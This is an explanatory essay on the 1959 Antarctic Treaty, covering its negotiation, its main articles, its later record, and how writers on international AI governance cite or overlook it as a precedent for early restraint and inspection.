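# The Antarctic Treaty as a precedent in writing on AI governance

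## What the Antarctic Treaty does and why it was signed

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. The treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and scientific research, bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, and suspends the question of who owns the land. It has been in force since 23 June 1961. Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) cite it as evidence that rival powers can agree on restraint before their competition becomes entrenched. How well it supports that claim depends on what the signatories promised and why.

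### The continent before 1959

By the 1940s seven states claimed territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Three of the claims overlapped on and around the peninsula that points toward South America. The British claim covered all of the Argentine one and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one (Hayton, *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, 1960). Nobody claimed the large sector called Marie Byrd Land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims and had made none of their own, though each held that its past activities entitled it to make one later.

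The quarrel had already led Argentina, Chile, Britain and the United States to send military expeditions south between 1943 and 1948, writes Marie Jacobsson, a lawyer at the Swedish foreign ministry, in a chapter of *Science Diplomacy* (edited by Berkman, Lang and colleagues, 2011). Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but the court dropped the case because Argentina did not accept its jurisdiction. The dispute embarrassed the United States, which was allied with Argentina, Britain and Chile and feared that the Soviet Union would exploit it.

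Several plans for governing Antarctica failed before the treaty. In 1948 the United States proposed that it and the seven claimants govern the continent jointly, in order to keep the Soviet Union out. The claimants did not want to pool their sovereignty. Julio Escudero, a Chilean law professor, suggested a much more limited declaration that would freeze everyone's legal position for five or ten years, so that nothing done in Antarctica during that time would affect it. In June 1950 the Soviet Union announced that it would not recognise the legality of any regime settled without it. Jacobsson traces most of the eventual treaty to these early drafts, but she found no proposal in them to demilitarise the continent, the provision that matters most to those who cite the treaty as arms control.

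The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, created an opening for the treaty. It brought twelve states into a shared Antarctic effort: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Their governments informally agreed not to argue about sovereignty while it lasted. But the programme also brought Soviet bases to Antarctica. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, a news report on the 1959 conference, said that three of the four active Soviet stations were in territory that Australia claimed. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position* expressed concern that the Soviet network was growing to eight or possibly nine stations.

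In the Department of State's (1958) minutes of a January meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, Ambassador Paul Daniels listed the questions Washington had to settle, including whether the Soviet Union would be easier to control inside an Antarctic regime or outside it. When the National Security Council (1958) discussed the policy on 6 March, the Joint Chiefs wanted the Soviet Union kept out and American claims made as soon as possible. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had started with the same view, but the minutes show that he gave it up because he saw no way to remove the Soviets except by force. He worried about military bases, though only twenty or more years ahead. He observed that everyone agreed military use of Antarctica was unlikely soon, but that nobody had thought much of Alaska either when the United States bought it.

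Donald Quarles, the acting Secretary of Defense, was not persuaded about the timing. He opposed any agreement with the Soviets that the United States could not enforce, and he thought Washington should conclude one when it intended to enforce it, not years earlier. President Eisenhower foresaw "a very tough inspection problem". The council adopted the new policy despite these concerns.

The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* weighed claiming territory before calling a conference against calling one without making a claim. Eisenhower chose the second option and invited the other eleven states in May 1958. About sixty secret preparatory meetings followed, then a six-week conference. Paul Berkman, in his chapter of Berkman and colleagues, credits Eisenhower's statesmanship and his use of science as a tool of diplomacy. The council's minutes also support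 a more pragmatic reading, that the United States invited the Soviet Union largely because it could not remove it from Antarctica.

### The working articles

The United Nations' text of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) runs to fourteen short articles, and about half of them do most of the work.

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. It still allows military personnel and equipment that support research or some other peaceful purpose. The US Navy, for example, was already spending heavily at McMurdo, in the sector New Zealand claims.

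Articles II and III continue the practices of the Geophysical Year. Scientists keep the freedom of research they had then, and the parties agree to share their research plans in advance, exchange staff between stations and make results freely available, though only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, also count Article III, alongside the inspection article, as a means by which the parties assure one another that nobody is breaking the military rules.

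Article IV made it possible for states to sign the treaty. Under its first part, a state that joins does not give up a territorial claim or the basis for a future one, or change its position on other states' claims. Under its second part, while the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does can support or undermine a claim or create new rights, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

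Take Argentina and Britain, which claim the same ground. Without the treaty, occupation helps to build legal title. Suppose Argentina opens a station on the disputed peninsula. Britain then has to protest or open a station of its own, because silence might later look like consent, and Argentina has the same reason to respond in turn. Now put both states under Article IV. The Argentine station adds nothing to Argentina's claim and takes nothing from Britain's, and the same would go for ten more stations. Britain can leave it alone, or send a scientist to visit. Each government can tell its own public, truthfully, that it has conceded nothing. If the treaty ever ended, the two would stand in law where they stood on the day it took effect. (The day matters a little. Hayton pointed out that the informal truce lapsed with the Geophysical Year, so anything states did on the ice between January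 1959 and the treaty's entry into force still earned full credit.)

The device also works between a claimant and a state that recognises no claims. Tucker Scully of the US State Department, another contributor to Berkman and colleagues, gives the example of an American scientist working in the sector New Zealand claims. New Zealand can hold that it is sovereign there and consented to the visit by joining the treaty, while the United States can hold that nobody is sovereign there and that it alone authorises its own citizen. The research goes ahead under the same rules either way. The drawback is that the question of ownership stays open for as long as the treaty lasts.

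Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. According to *Beyond Article V* (McGee and Shibata, 2026), the United States and Britain had wanted to allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions. They gave way under pressure from the Soviet Union and from Argentina, Australia and Chile, which feared fallout. The ban does not cover reactors, and the United States ran a small one at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972.

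Article VI applies the treaty to the area south of 60° south latitude, including the ice shelves, but preserves every state's rights on the high seas there. The military ban therefore applies much more clearly to the land and ice than to the surrounding ocean, where ships keep their ordinary freedom of navigation.

Article VII deals with the inspection problem Eisenhower had foreseen. Each state with a vote under the treaty may appoint its own nationals as observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". They may inspect every station, installation and piece of equipment, as well as ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. The same states may also observe any area from the air. The article does not require notice of a visit, cap the number of visits or let the host refuse one. It does require every party to announce in advance its expeditions,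 its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. Under Article VIII, observers on duty are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own country. The observers work for individual governments because the treaty creates no international agency to employ them.

This was a lot to agree to in 1959. The Soviet Union had rejected Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial reconnaissance four years earlier, and Press and McGee describe on-site inspection of national facilities as a sticking point for the Soviets throughout the period.

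Article IX sets up regular meetings at which the twelve original signatories always have a seat. A state that joins later has one only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for instance by running a station or sending an expedition. Leary and Jabour, in *The resilience of scientific co-operation as a foundational principle*, therefore call science the currency for gaining a role in governing the continent. States with a seat are called Consultative Parties. A measure takes effect only when all of them have approved it, so each has a veto, and the claimants would not have accepted less. These meetings led to the later agreements of the Antarctic Treaty System, including a ban on mining, which the 1959 text does not regulate.

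The treaty provides for no penalties, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. Hayton reports that the United States and Britain pressed for some compulsory jurisdiction and that the Soviet Union and the Latin American states refused. But the treaty is difficult to leave. On Hayton's reading, the original signatories could not withdraw for the first thirty years. After that, any Consultative Party could call a review conference, and a state could withdraw if an amendment approved there failed to come into force within two years.

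### What each superpower gained and gave up

The United States gained a promise that the Soviet Union would build no military bases in Antarctica, and the right to inspect. It kept access to the whole continent, which mattered at McMurdo, where Admiral Arleigh Burke had worried about "building a house on someone else's lot". Its three quarrelling allies lost their main reason to confront one another. In exchange, the United States gave up the chance to claim territory on the basis of decades of expeditions. *A ‘sort’ of self-denial*, a history of American Antarctic policy in the 1950s, calls this a forfeit because many officials thought a formal claim was more important than the treaty's scientific and cooperative aims. The United States also accepted that the Soviet Union would have a vote, and with it a veto, despite the objections of the Joint Chiefs.

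The Soviet Union obtained the seat it had demanded since 1950, on equal terms with states that had tried to shut it out. It could keep its stations where they were, despite Australia's claim. It won the full ban on nuclear explosions, and no court could summon it without its consent. Like the United States, it gave up military use of the continent. It also gave up the option of a claim based on the voyages of the Russian navigators Bellingshausen and Lazarev. Its larger concession was to let foreign inspectors into its Antarctic installations at any time. It could agree to this probably because opening research stations on the ice was a much smaller concession than opening missile plants at home would have been.

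The treaty ended no American military programme. Dulles saw no near-term use for Antarctica, and Burke doubted that bases there were practicable at all. The United States gave up mostly territorial ambitions, along with any military uses that might have emerged decades later.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The treaty that writers most often compare with the Antarctic Treaty is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its Article II forbids national claims in space, whereas the Antarctic Treaty only froze them. Article IV bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies, in wording close to the Antarctic text. In orbit it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. That ban does not cover conventional weapons or, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out, ballistic missiles that carry nuclear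 warheads through space. Article XII opens stations on the Moon to visitors from other parties, but only on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable advance notice, and it gives no right to inspect satellites in orbit. A party may withdraw on one year's notice.

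## Who cites the treaty in writing on AI, and for what claim

The Antarctic Treaty is missing from several works on AI governance where a reader might expect it. Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, has collected historical precedents for governing the technology, but does not name the treaty in *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay that draws on more than twenty cases of technological restraint. It is also absent from the historical successes and failures of governance that Maas collects from other scholars in *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a long literature review, and from the slides of Maas's 2024 talk, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who argued in July 2026 for anticipatory arms control (limits that states agree before a weapon is in service), do not mention it either. The Outer Space Treaty,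 by contrast, has two entries in the 2023 review.

To judge the argument from Antarctica, one has to look at how these writers use other precedents and ask whether Antarctica could be used the same way. The answer depends on the claim. A writer may cite the treaty only to show that rival powers can agree on restraint early. One genuine case is enough for that, because it disproves the view that such agreements are impossible. Another writer may argue that negotiators on AI could copy a particular provision, such as the right to inspect any station without notice. That argument needs evidence that the provision worked, and that whatever made it work in Antarctica also holds for AI. The boldest claim is that an AI agreement is likely. Supporting it requires examining failures as well as successes, and giving some reason to think that AI belongs with the successes.

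The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, draws part of this distinction in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft discusses precedents for each article, but MIRI warns that a precedent shows only that states can carry out a plan, not that the plan would be effective. MIRI's reasons for expecting the agreement to work are often specific to AI.

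### Early restraint is possible

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas uses history to dispute the common pessimistic view that military and economic competition makes powerful technologies irresistible, and that anyone who holds back leaves them to someone less scrupulous. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and states gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

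Maas suspects that the real number of such cases is higher, because people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while weapons nobody built get little mention, if they are recorded at all. When a state turns down a promising technology, later observers also tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to develop it if it had been workable. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true. In other cases states held back because of infighting or diplomatic haggling, and in a few because of real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

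Many of these examples involve a government dropping its own project, so they are good evidence that technology can be stopped but weaker evidence that rivals can agree to stop together. Adding Antarctica would strengthen the list on the second point. However, good documentary evidence supports the deflating explanation Maas warns about, since neither Dulles nor Admiral Burke saw much near-term military use for the continent. The treaty therefore shows that rivals can agree early, at least where neither expects to lose much by it.

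Maas's 2023 review lists the Outer Space Treaty twice, once as a successful early effort to set policy for safe innovation in a new area of science, and once as an example of how geopolitics and expert advice both shape governments' responses to scientific breakthroughs. Each entry is about a line long and does not analyse the treaty. Both cite Verity Harding's 2020 essay *Lessons from History*, published by the Bennett Institute at Cambridge, on what past breakthroughs can teach people working on AI. The other cases that Maas credits to Harding, none of which concerns Antarctica, are Britain's Warnock Committee and 1990 law on human embryology, the creation of ICANN (the organisation that coordinates internet domain names), and Europe's ban on genetically modified crops.

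Only one of Harding's four cases, the Outer Space Treaty, is an arms control agreement between military rivals, so it is the only one that can support a claim about the United States and China. Britain's regulation of embryo research, for example, did not require Soviet agreement. The Antarctic Treaty would be the natural second case, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it eight years before the Outer Space Treaty. But the two treaties are not independent evidence. The ban on military bases on the Moon closely follows the Antarctic wording, so the earlier treaty probably made the later one easier to reach.

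In the same part of the review, Maas also warns against counting the space treaty as a success. He records that the United States has resisted proposed restraints on space weapons since 2000, using a range of diplomatic tactics to keep the law permissive. This was possible because the 1967 treaty did not restrict conventional weapons in orbit, which shows that states can agree early and still leave the most contested part of a problem for later.

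In the 2024 talk, Maas uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why early agreement would be worth having. While a technology is new, regulators do not know enough about its uses and effects to regulate it well. By the time they do, companies and governments have built their plans around it, and those who benefit will resist control. On this account, the best time to act is before anyone is sure what to prohibit. Maas cites the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of the 1940s for international control of nuclear technology, as a missed chance that led to decades of delay. The 2023 review adds a case closer to AI. In the mid-2000s, campaigners tried to put "killer robots" on the humanitarian disarmament agenda and failed because others found the subject too speculative.

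Maas also sees the opposite risk. International lawyers have sometimes acted on technologies that then failed to arrive, or took far longer than expected. The 2024 slides mention a 1950s debate about a "Center of the Earth Treaty", later plans for a global weather-control regime, and the deep-seabed mining provisions in the law of the sea. Donald Quarles made roughly this complaint about the timing of an Antarctic agreement. Antarctica is a useful case because states reached an early agreement despite that objection. It is harder to tell whether they acted early enough that they gave up little, or so early that they gave up nothing and the agreement prevented nothing.

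The treaties that researchers more often cite for military AI provide little evidence about early restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, names four: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. All four dealt with kinds of weapon that states had already developed. They are evidence that rivals can reduce or give up weapons they have, which is arguably harder than forgoing them in advance, but not that rivals will agree to limits before they have them. The Antarctic Treaty could provide that evidence.

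### Provisions worth copying

People who draft AI treaties borrow most visibly from nuclear and chemical arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a limit on compute, the processing power used to train AI systems. It takes principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier proposal for an AI safety treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the objectives of such agreements and on exit from them, cites START and its successor New START, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The Antarctic Treaty, in which Hayton found a thirty-year bar on withdrawal, would be an unusual addition to that list.

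MIRI's draft cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves each country to settle the details of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). MIRI's drafters think an AI agreement might do likewise. The Antarctic Treaty does nearly the opposite and sets out the right of access in its own text, in Article VII. A drafter who preferred the Antarctic method would need to know how often governments have used that right, whether their observers could have detected a violation, and whether a government would accept foreign observers on the same terms at sites it cared about more than a research station.

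*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) makes better use of precedent than a bare citation does. Its case studies of international security agreements cover the same questions, including what each agreement is for, how the parties govern it, and whether any state has been suspected of breaking it. The Antarctic Treaty's text sets out its purpose and governance, but assessing compliance requires evidence of what the parties did in the decades after 1961, which a one-line reference to the treaty doesn't provide.

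Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this sort of neglect is common. They criticise many proposals for international AI institutions for skipping the details of treaty design and relying on superficial analogies, which risks leading states to imitate an institution that does not suit the problem. In the 2024 talk, Maas explains that governments are strongly tempted to copy an existing model because setting up a new organisation is complicated, their knowledge is limited, and copying reduces their uncertainty and costs.

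Villalobos and Maas suggest a framework convention, a treaty that sets general obligations and leaves the specifics to later agreements called protocols. They worry that many framework conventions have achieved little, so they favour a hybrid that would include firm rules from the start on the points where states already agree. The Antarctic Treaty System grew in a somewhat similar way, as the parties began with a few firm bans and negotiated further agreements at their regular meetings. This sequence may be more worth studying as a model for AI than any single article of the treaty.

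The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but Villalobos and Maas also point out in their chapter that it makes exceptions for national security, national defence and private actors. The Antarctic Treaty is strictest about military activity, which the AI convention does not cover.

The AI organisation that Maas outlines also differs from the Antarctic Treaty in structure. It would have a secretariat, strong enforcement, a way to bring disputes before the International Court of Justice or a new tribunal, and majority voting instead of consensus, so that members can update the rules as AI changes. The Antarctic Treaty is almost the opposite, with vetoes and no penalties or compulsory jurisdiction, and those were the terms on which the superpowers and the claimants were willing to sign. Their acceptance of a far weaker arrangement in 1959 therefore gives little reason to expect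 that rivals would accept the organisation Maas describes.

The treaty may be absent from the talk because it works through national inspectors and periodic meetings, which makes it hard to place in a catalogue of organisations. Maas sorts proposals for AI into seven types of institution, with past examples of each, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for building scientific consensus, the IAEA for enforcing restrictions and the physics laboratory CERN for joint research. Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, is also concerned with structure. It has chapters on how AI changes international law and on the "regime complex", the patchwork of overlapping institutions and agreements that governs AI. The last main chapter sets out five steps for thinking about such a patchwork. No chapter title refers to a particular treaty.

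*Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, a historical study, finds that American officials at first justified arms control in Antarctica as an isolated undertaking, but several people involved in the negotiations soon saw possibilities elsewhere. Later arms control initiatives took broad inspiration from the treaty, though differences between regions limited what negotiators could adapt. If specific terms were hard to adapt even to other regions, negotiators of an AI agreement could borrow the general idea but would probably have to write most of the terms afresh.

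### Whether an AI agreement is likely

Maas concludes in the Verfassungsblog essay that the record of restraint is better than a calculation of state interests would suggest, and better than people often expected at the time. This is a reason to be less pessimistic, but Maas does not predict an agreement. The record doesn't show how likely restraint is, partly because Maas went looking for cases of it. An estimate would also have to count the occasions on which governments considered restraint and went ahead with the technology.

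Somebody has attempted such a count for nuclear weapons. In the 2023 review, Maas reports that 74 states decided to build or use nuclear reactors, and that 69 of them were at some time potentially able to pursue nuclear weapons. Ten of those 69, about one in seven, acquired them. Seven more started a weapons programme and abandoned it, and there is evidence that another 14 to 23 considered using their nuclear infrastructure for weapons and decided against it. These figures are much more informative than a list of cases of restraint, because they include the states that acquired weapons.

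The figures for the 69 states don't measure the chance of an early agreement between rivals. Most of those states were not competing with an equal, and Maas attributes the outcome to a mixture of norms, treaties, export controls, domestic politics and American pressure. The review offers only scattered cases of attempts at early agreement. The Baruch Plan and the 1920s plans for world control of aviation failed, while the Outer Space Treaty succeeded. Adding the Antarctic Treaty would make two successes in four attempts, but this doesn't imply a fifty per cent chance of success, because the list leaves out attempts that never got far enough to become famous, and a different historian would pick a different four.

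*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares proposals made since 2023 to find where they agree and disagree. It recommends a treaty under which any AI development above a set amount of compute would face audits of the models and of the developer's information security and governance, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. Such a review can show which terms the people writing proposals favour, but not that the US and Chinese governments would accept them.

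Predictions depend most on how similar AI is to the earlier cases, and Maas is fairly gloomy about that similarity. The Verfassungsblog essay names several features that seem to have helped governments hold back on their own: long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in control of the technology, and public aversion to it. AI has these features weakly or not at all, and Maas adds that it also lacks many of the features that have made coordinated weapons bans possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) draws on the wider history of arms control and likewise concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on specific uses may be possible.

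## What the treaty's history and other arms control agreements show

The United States was the strongest nuclear power of the day, and the Eisenhower administration treated Antarctica as an isolated case because it did not want to accept terms there that it might have to resist elsewhere. In *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, an essay that draws on the longer article *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, Musto (2019) writes that the administration liked the continent's isolation because whatever it agreed to there would seemingly "not influence [broader] disarmament negotiations, either favorably or unfavorably".

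Other negotiators soon had larger hopes. Argentina's delegates, who had pushed hardest for the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, celebrated principles they thought mattered well beyond Antarctica. The South Africans hoped the treaty would help free the rest of the world from the threat of war. Even Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, came to agree, and told Congress that the treaty set a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. He also argued that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected this treaty but kept demanding verified arms control from everyone else.

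Phleger was defending the treaty before Congress, so his testimony is weak evidence of the treaty's eventual effects. The texts later negotiators wrote are better evidence.

### What later negotiators copied

The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty copied the Antarctic Treaty's bans on military activity almost word for word, but not its inspection provisions. According to Musto, the United States wanted the same unrestricted access in space that it had in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union replied that safety required reciprocal visits approved in advance, and the Soviet position prevailed.

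The two sides swapped roles in the negotiations for the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which covers the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal strip. Officials from both superpowers treated Antarctica as a practical precedent. The Soviet Union proposed to demilitarise the seabed completely, as in Antarctica. The United States got the ban narrowed to nuclear weapons, arguing that this would be easier to enforce and would still deal with the greatest threat. In both negotiations, one superpower asked for the full Antarctic terms and the other cut them back to the parts that required little of it.

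Latin American governments agreed on a nuclear-free zone in 1967. Their diplomats were dismissive of the Antarctic Treaty because it had denuclearised an area "of eternal snow", while their own treaty covered a densely populated region.

Some diplomats and journalists made the broader claim that the Antarctic Treaty built the confidence that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. This is much harder to establish than borrowed wording. The Cuban missile crisis, which came between the Antarctic Treaty and the test ban, probably did more to push governments toward arms control than six weeks of negotiations on Antarctica.

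### Why the Arctic has no such treaty

People have proposed an Arctic version of the treaty from the beginning. In late 1959, an American editorial argued that such a treaty would make it harder for the superpowers to fire missiles at each other. More recently, a former New Zealand disarmament minister called for a nuclear-free Arctic and said the Antarctic Treaty already provided the model.

Musto gives several reasons why the Antarctic model does not fit the Arctic. The Arctic includes American and Russian territory, so an agreement would restrict what two nuclear powers may do within their own borders. Their nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades. As the ice melts, shipping routes, oil and gas become easier to reach, and both countries have increased their military operations. Even a word-for-word copy of the Antarctic Treaty would not restrict the submarines, because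 the treaty preserves the freedom of the high seas and much of the Arctic is ocean.

Arctic governments also prefer the institutions they already have. The Arctic Council, a forum of eight states and six indigenous organisations, may not discuss military matters. In the Ilulissat Declaration of 2008, five Arctic states, including Russia and the United States, said they saw no need for a comprehensive new legal regime for the Arctic Ocean. The prospects for such a regime have not improved since. Fulco's *US-China Competition In Arctic Intensifies* describes a meeting of the Chinese and Russian heads of government on 21 October 2026 that focused on cooperation in the Arctic, where the two countries increasingly challenge the United States and its allies.

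The two poles make a useful comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union faced each other at both, in the same years and in similar weather. Diplomats acted before the armed forces arrived in Antarctica, but too late in the Arctic. The armed forces went north early because the shortest routes between the two countries run over the North Pole, and those routes would also have been an obstacle to an Arctic treaty proposed in 1945. The polar comparison therefore cannot separate the advantage of acting early from the advantage of acting where neither side has much to lose. When writers cite Antarctica as a precedent for early restraint, their argument usually depends on the advantage of acting early.

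### How Antarctica compares with other attempts

A larger set of cases might separate them. Scharre and Lamberth assembled one for their 2022 report at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and condensed it in a 2023 journal article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. The historical cases run from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They are not a random sample, but Scharre and Lamberth deliberately included failures, which most lists of precedents leave out.

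Lamberth and Scharre explain the outcomes with two tests. The first is desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it is. The second is feasibility, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them have to agree. An attempt is most likely to succeed when it does well on both. They count an agreement as successful if it restrains what states do, whatever its legal form, and they find that legal status makes little difference. States mostly keep to limits for fear that an enemy will answer a violation in kind.

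The report's summary table rates each attempt. These are its verdicts on some attempts to restrict new weapons or keep weapons out of new places:

| Restriction | Agreement | Rating by Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped from balloons | Hague, 1899 and 1907 | Short-lived |
| Asphyxiating gas in projectiles | Hague, 1899 | Failed in the First World War |
| Air attacks on undefended cities | Hague, 1907 | Failed |
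| Weapons in Antarctica | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Successful |
| Weapons of mass destruction in space | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Successful |
| Weapons on the Moon | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Successful |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Successful |

In each of the early failures, delegates at The Hague wrote rules for technologies whose development they could not foresee. They banned only gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. They protected "undefended" cities without realising how poorly any city could defend itself against bombers. Banning military activity from a place avoids this difficulty. The Antarctic negotiators did not need to predict new weapons, because they excluded military measures of every kind from a continent with a clear boundary.

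The 2023 article lists the successes of preemptive arms control as blinding lasers, biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases in Antarctica or on the Moon. Two of these cases were not strictly preemptive. Several states had developed biological weapons before the 1972 convention, and the United States had tried weather modification in Vietnam before governments agreed to forbid it. The remaining cases are blinding lasers and restrictions on four places, the seabed, space, Antarctica and the Moon. The restrictions on space and the Moon both come from the Outer Space Treaty, whose drafters had copied from the Antarctic Treaty.

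The remaining cases do have low military value in common. Scharre and Lamberth write that prohibitions in new domains have succeeded only where the rule was clear and deploying the weapons had little value. Nuclear missiles on land and in submarines already did most of what a warhead in orbit or on the seabed could have done. The ban on blinding lasers is narrow, and armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

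Senior American officials doubted Antarctica's military usefulness before they signed the treaty, so the judgement that weapons there were not worth having does not rest on hindsight. Without that evidence, the argument would risk being circular, inferring that a weapon had little value from the fact that nobody deployed it. The main complication is Musto's statement that Washington led the negotiations partly because it feared the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons there. The danger Dulles described to the National Security Council in 1958 was less urgent, at twenty or more years away. Officials may have disagreed, or the fear may have grown as the talks went on. If the fear was widespread, the treaty did more to prevent deployment than the council's minutes suggest. Even so, a "successful" rating does not show whether states held back because of the treaty or would have stayed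 away regardless.

States sometimes agree to give up weapons that have real military value. Chemical weapons are useful even when they kill few people, because they force an enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing, yet most states have given them up. But they did so after armies had used gas on a huge scale. It is hard to find a case in which rivals renounced in advance something that both expected to be decisive.

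### Inspection in other treaties

The Antarctic right of inspection looks more unusual when compared with other arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, from a database at Uppsala University, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

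Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable. The Antarctic Treaty, which they do not discuss, fits this conclusion poorly. The superpowers had little trust in each other in 1959 and still accepted inspection, though only of stations that held few secrets. The treaty would also be hard to place on the four-level scale, because its inspectors work for rival governments rather than an independent body.

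The Uppsala figures are a useful rough guide, but they come from a two-day research event, and the classification seems loose in places. For instance, Wan and colleagues place the SALT agreements of the 1970s in the heyday of independent inspection, while Lamberth and Scharre report that the parties to SALT relied on their own intelligence. An agreement can also hold without inspectors. The 1925 protocol against gas had no formal verification, yet it largely held on the battlefields of the Second World War.

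### How the treaty has performed

The Antarctic Treaty has an excellent record on its central promise. Nobody has fought a war or exploded a nuclear device on the continent since the treaty came into force. *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls it an unprecedented guarantee of peace and stability. *Pax Antarctica*, a pre-1991 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that keeping the treaty is in states' own interest because it lets them cut their costs and avoid conflict without losing anything they consider important.

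Admirers of the treaty often mention the Falklands War. The Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank, points out that Britain and Argentina both stayed engaged in Antarctic diplomacy while they were fighting in 1982. That is impressive evidence for the habit of cooperation, but weaker evidence for the military ban's effectiveness, because the fighting took place north of 60° south, outside the treaty area.

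States still use the treaty's right of inspection. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that the United States inspected stations of Australia, China, India and Russia in January 2026, and that the parties welcomed its report. New START expired a month later, so the United States could inspect a Russian research station in Antarctica but had no agreed means of monitoring Russia's nuclear arsenal.

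The system has much more trouble making new rules. When the parties met in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because it is losing its sea ice. China and Russia opposed the proposal, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*, and it failed because decisions require consensus. The 29 Consultative Parties also could not agree to give a vote to Canada, Belarus or Türkiye. Daily Maverick (2026), a South African news outlet, reported on 12 May that Ukraine was blocking Belarus while China and Russia blocked Canada, and that both applications had stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The parties' old custom of keeping outside disputes out of their meetings has clearly weakened.

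The meeting did produce some decisions. The parties created two new protected areas, revised the plans for thirteen others and passed a resolution on exchanging information. They left a framework for the growing tourist trade to further talks. ASOC's *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026), from a coalition of environmental groups, called the pace of decisions dangerously slow. But Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, reports that the minutes appeared within a month, which may be a record for a system that critics have long found secretive.

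The commission that manages marine life around Antarctica has been deadlocked for longer. In 2026 it failed for the tenth year in a row to agree on a new marine reserve (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). It promised a network of reserves in 2009 and has created two. China and Russia have done much of the blocking, although China now appears to have proposed a reserve of its own (Walters, 2026, *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*).

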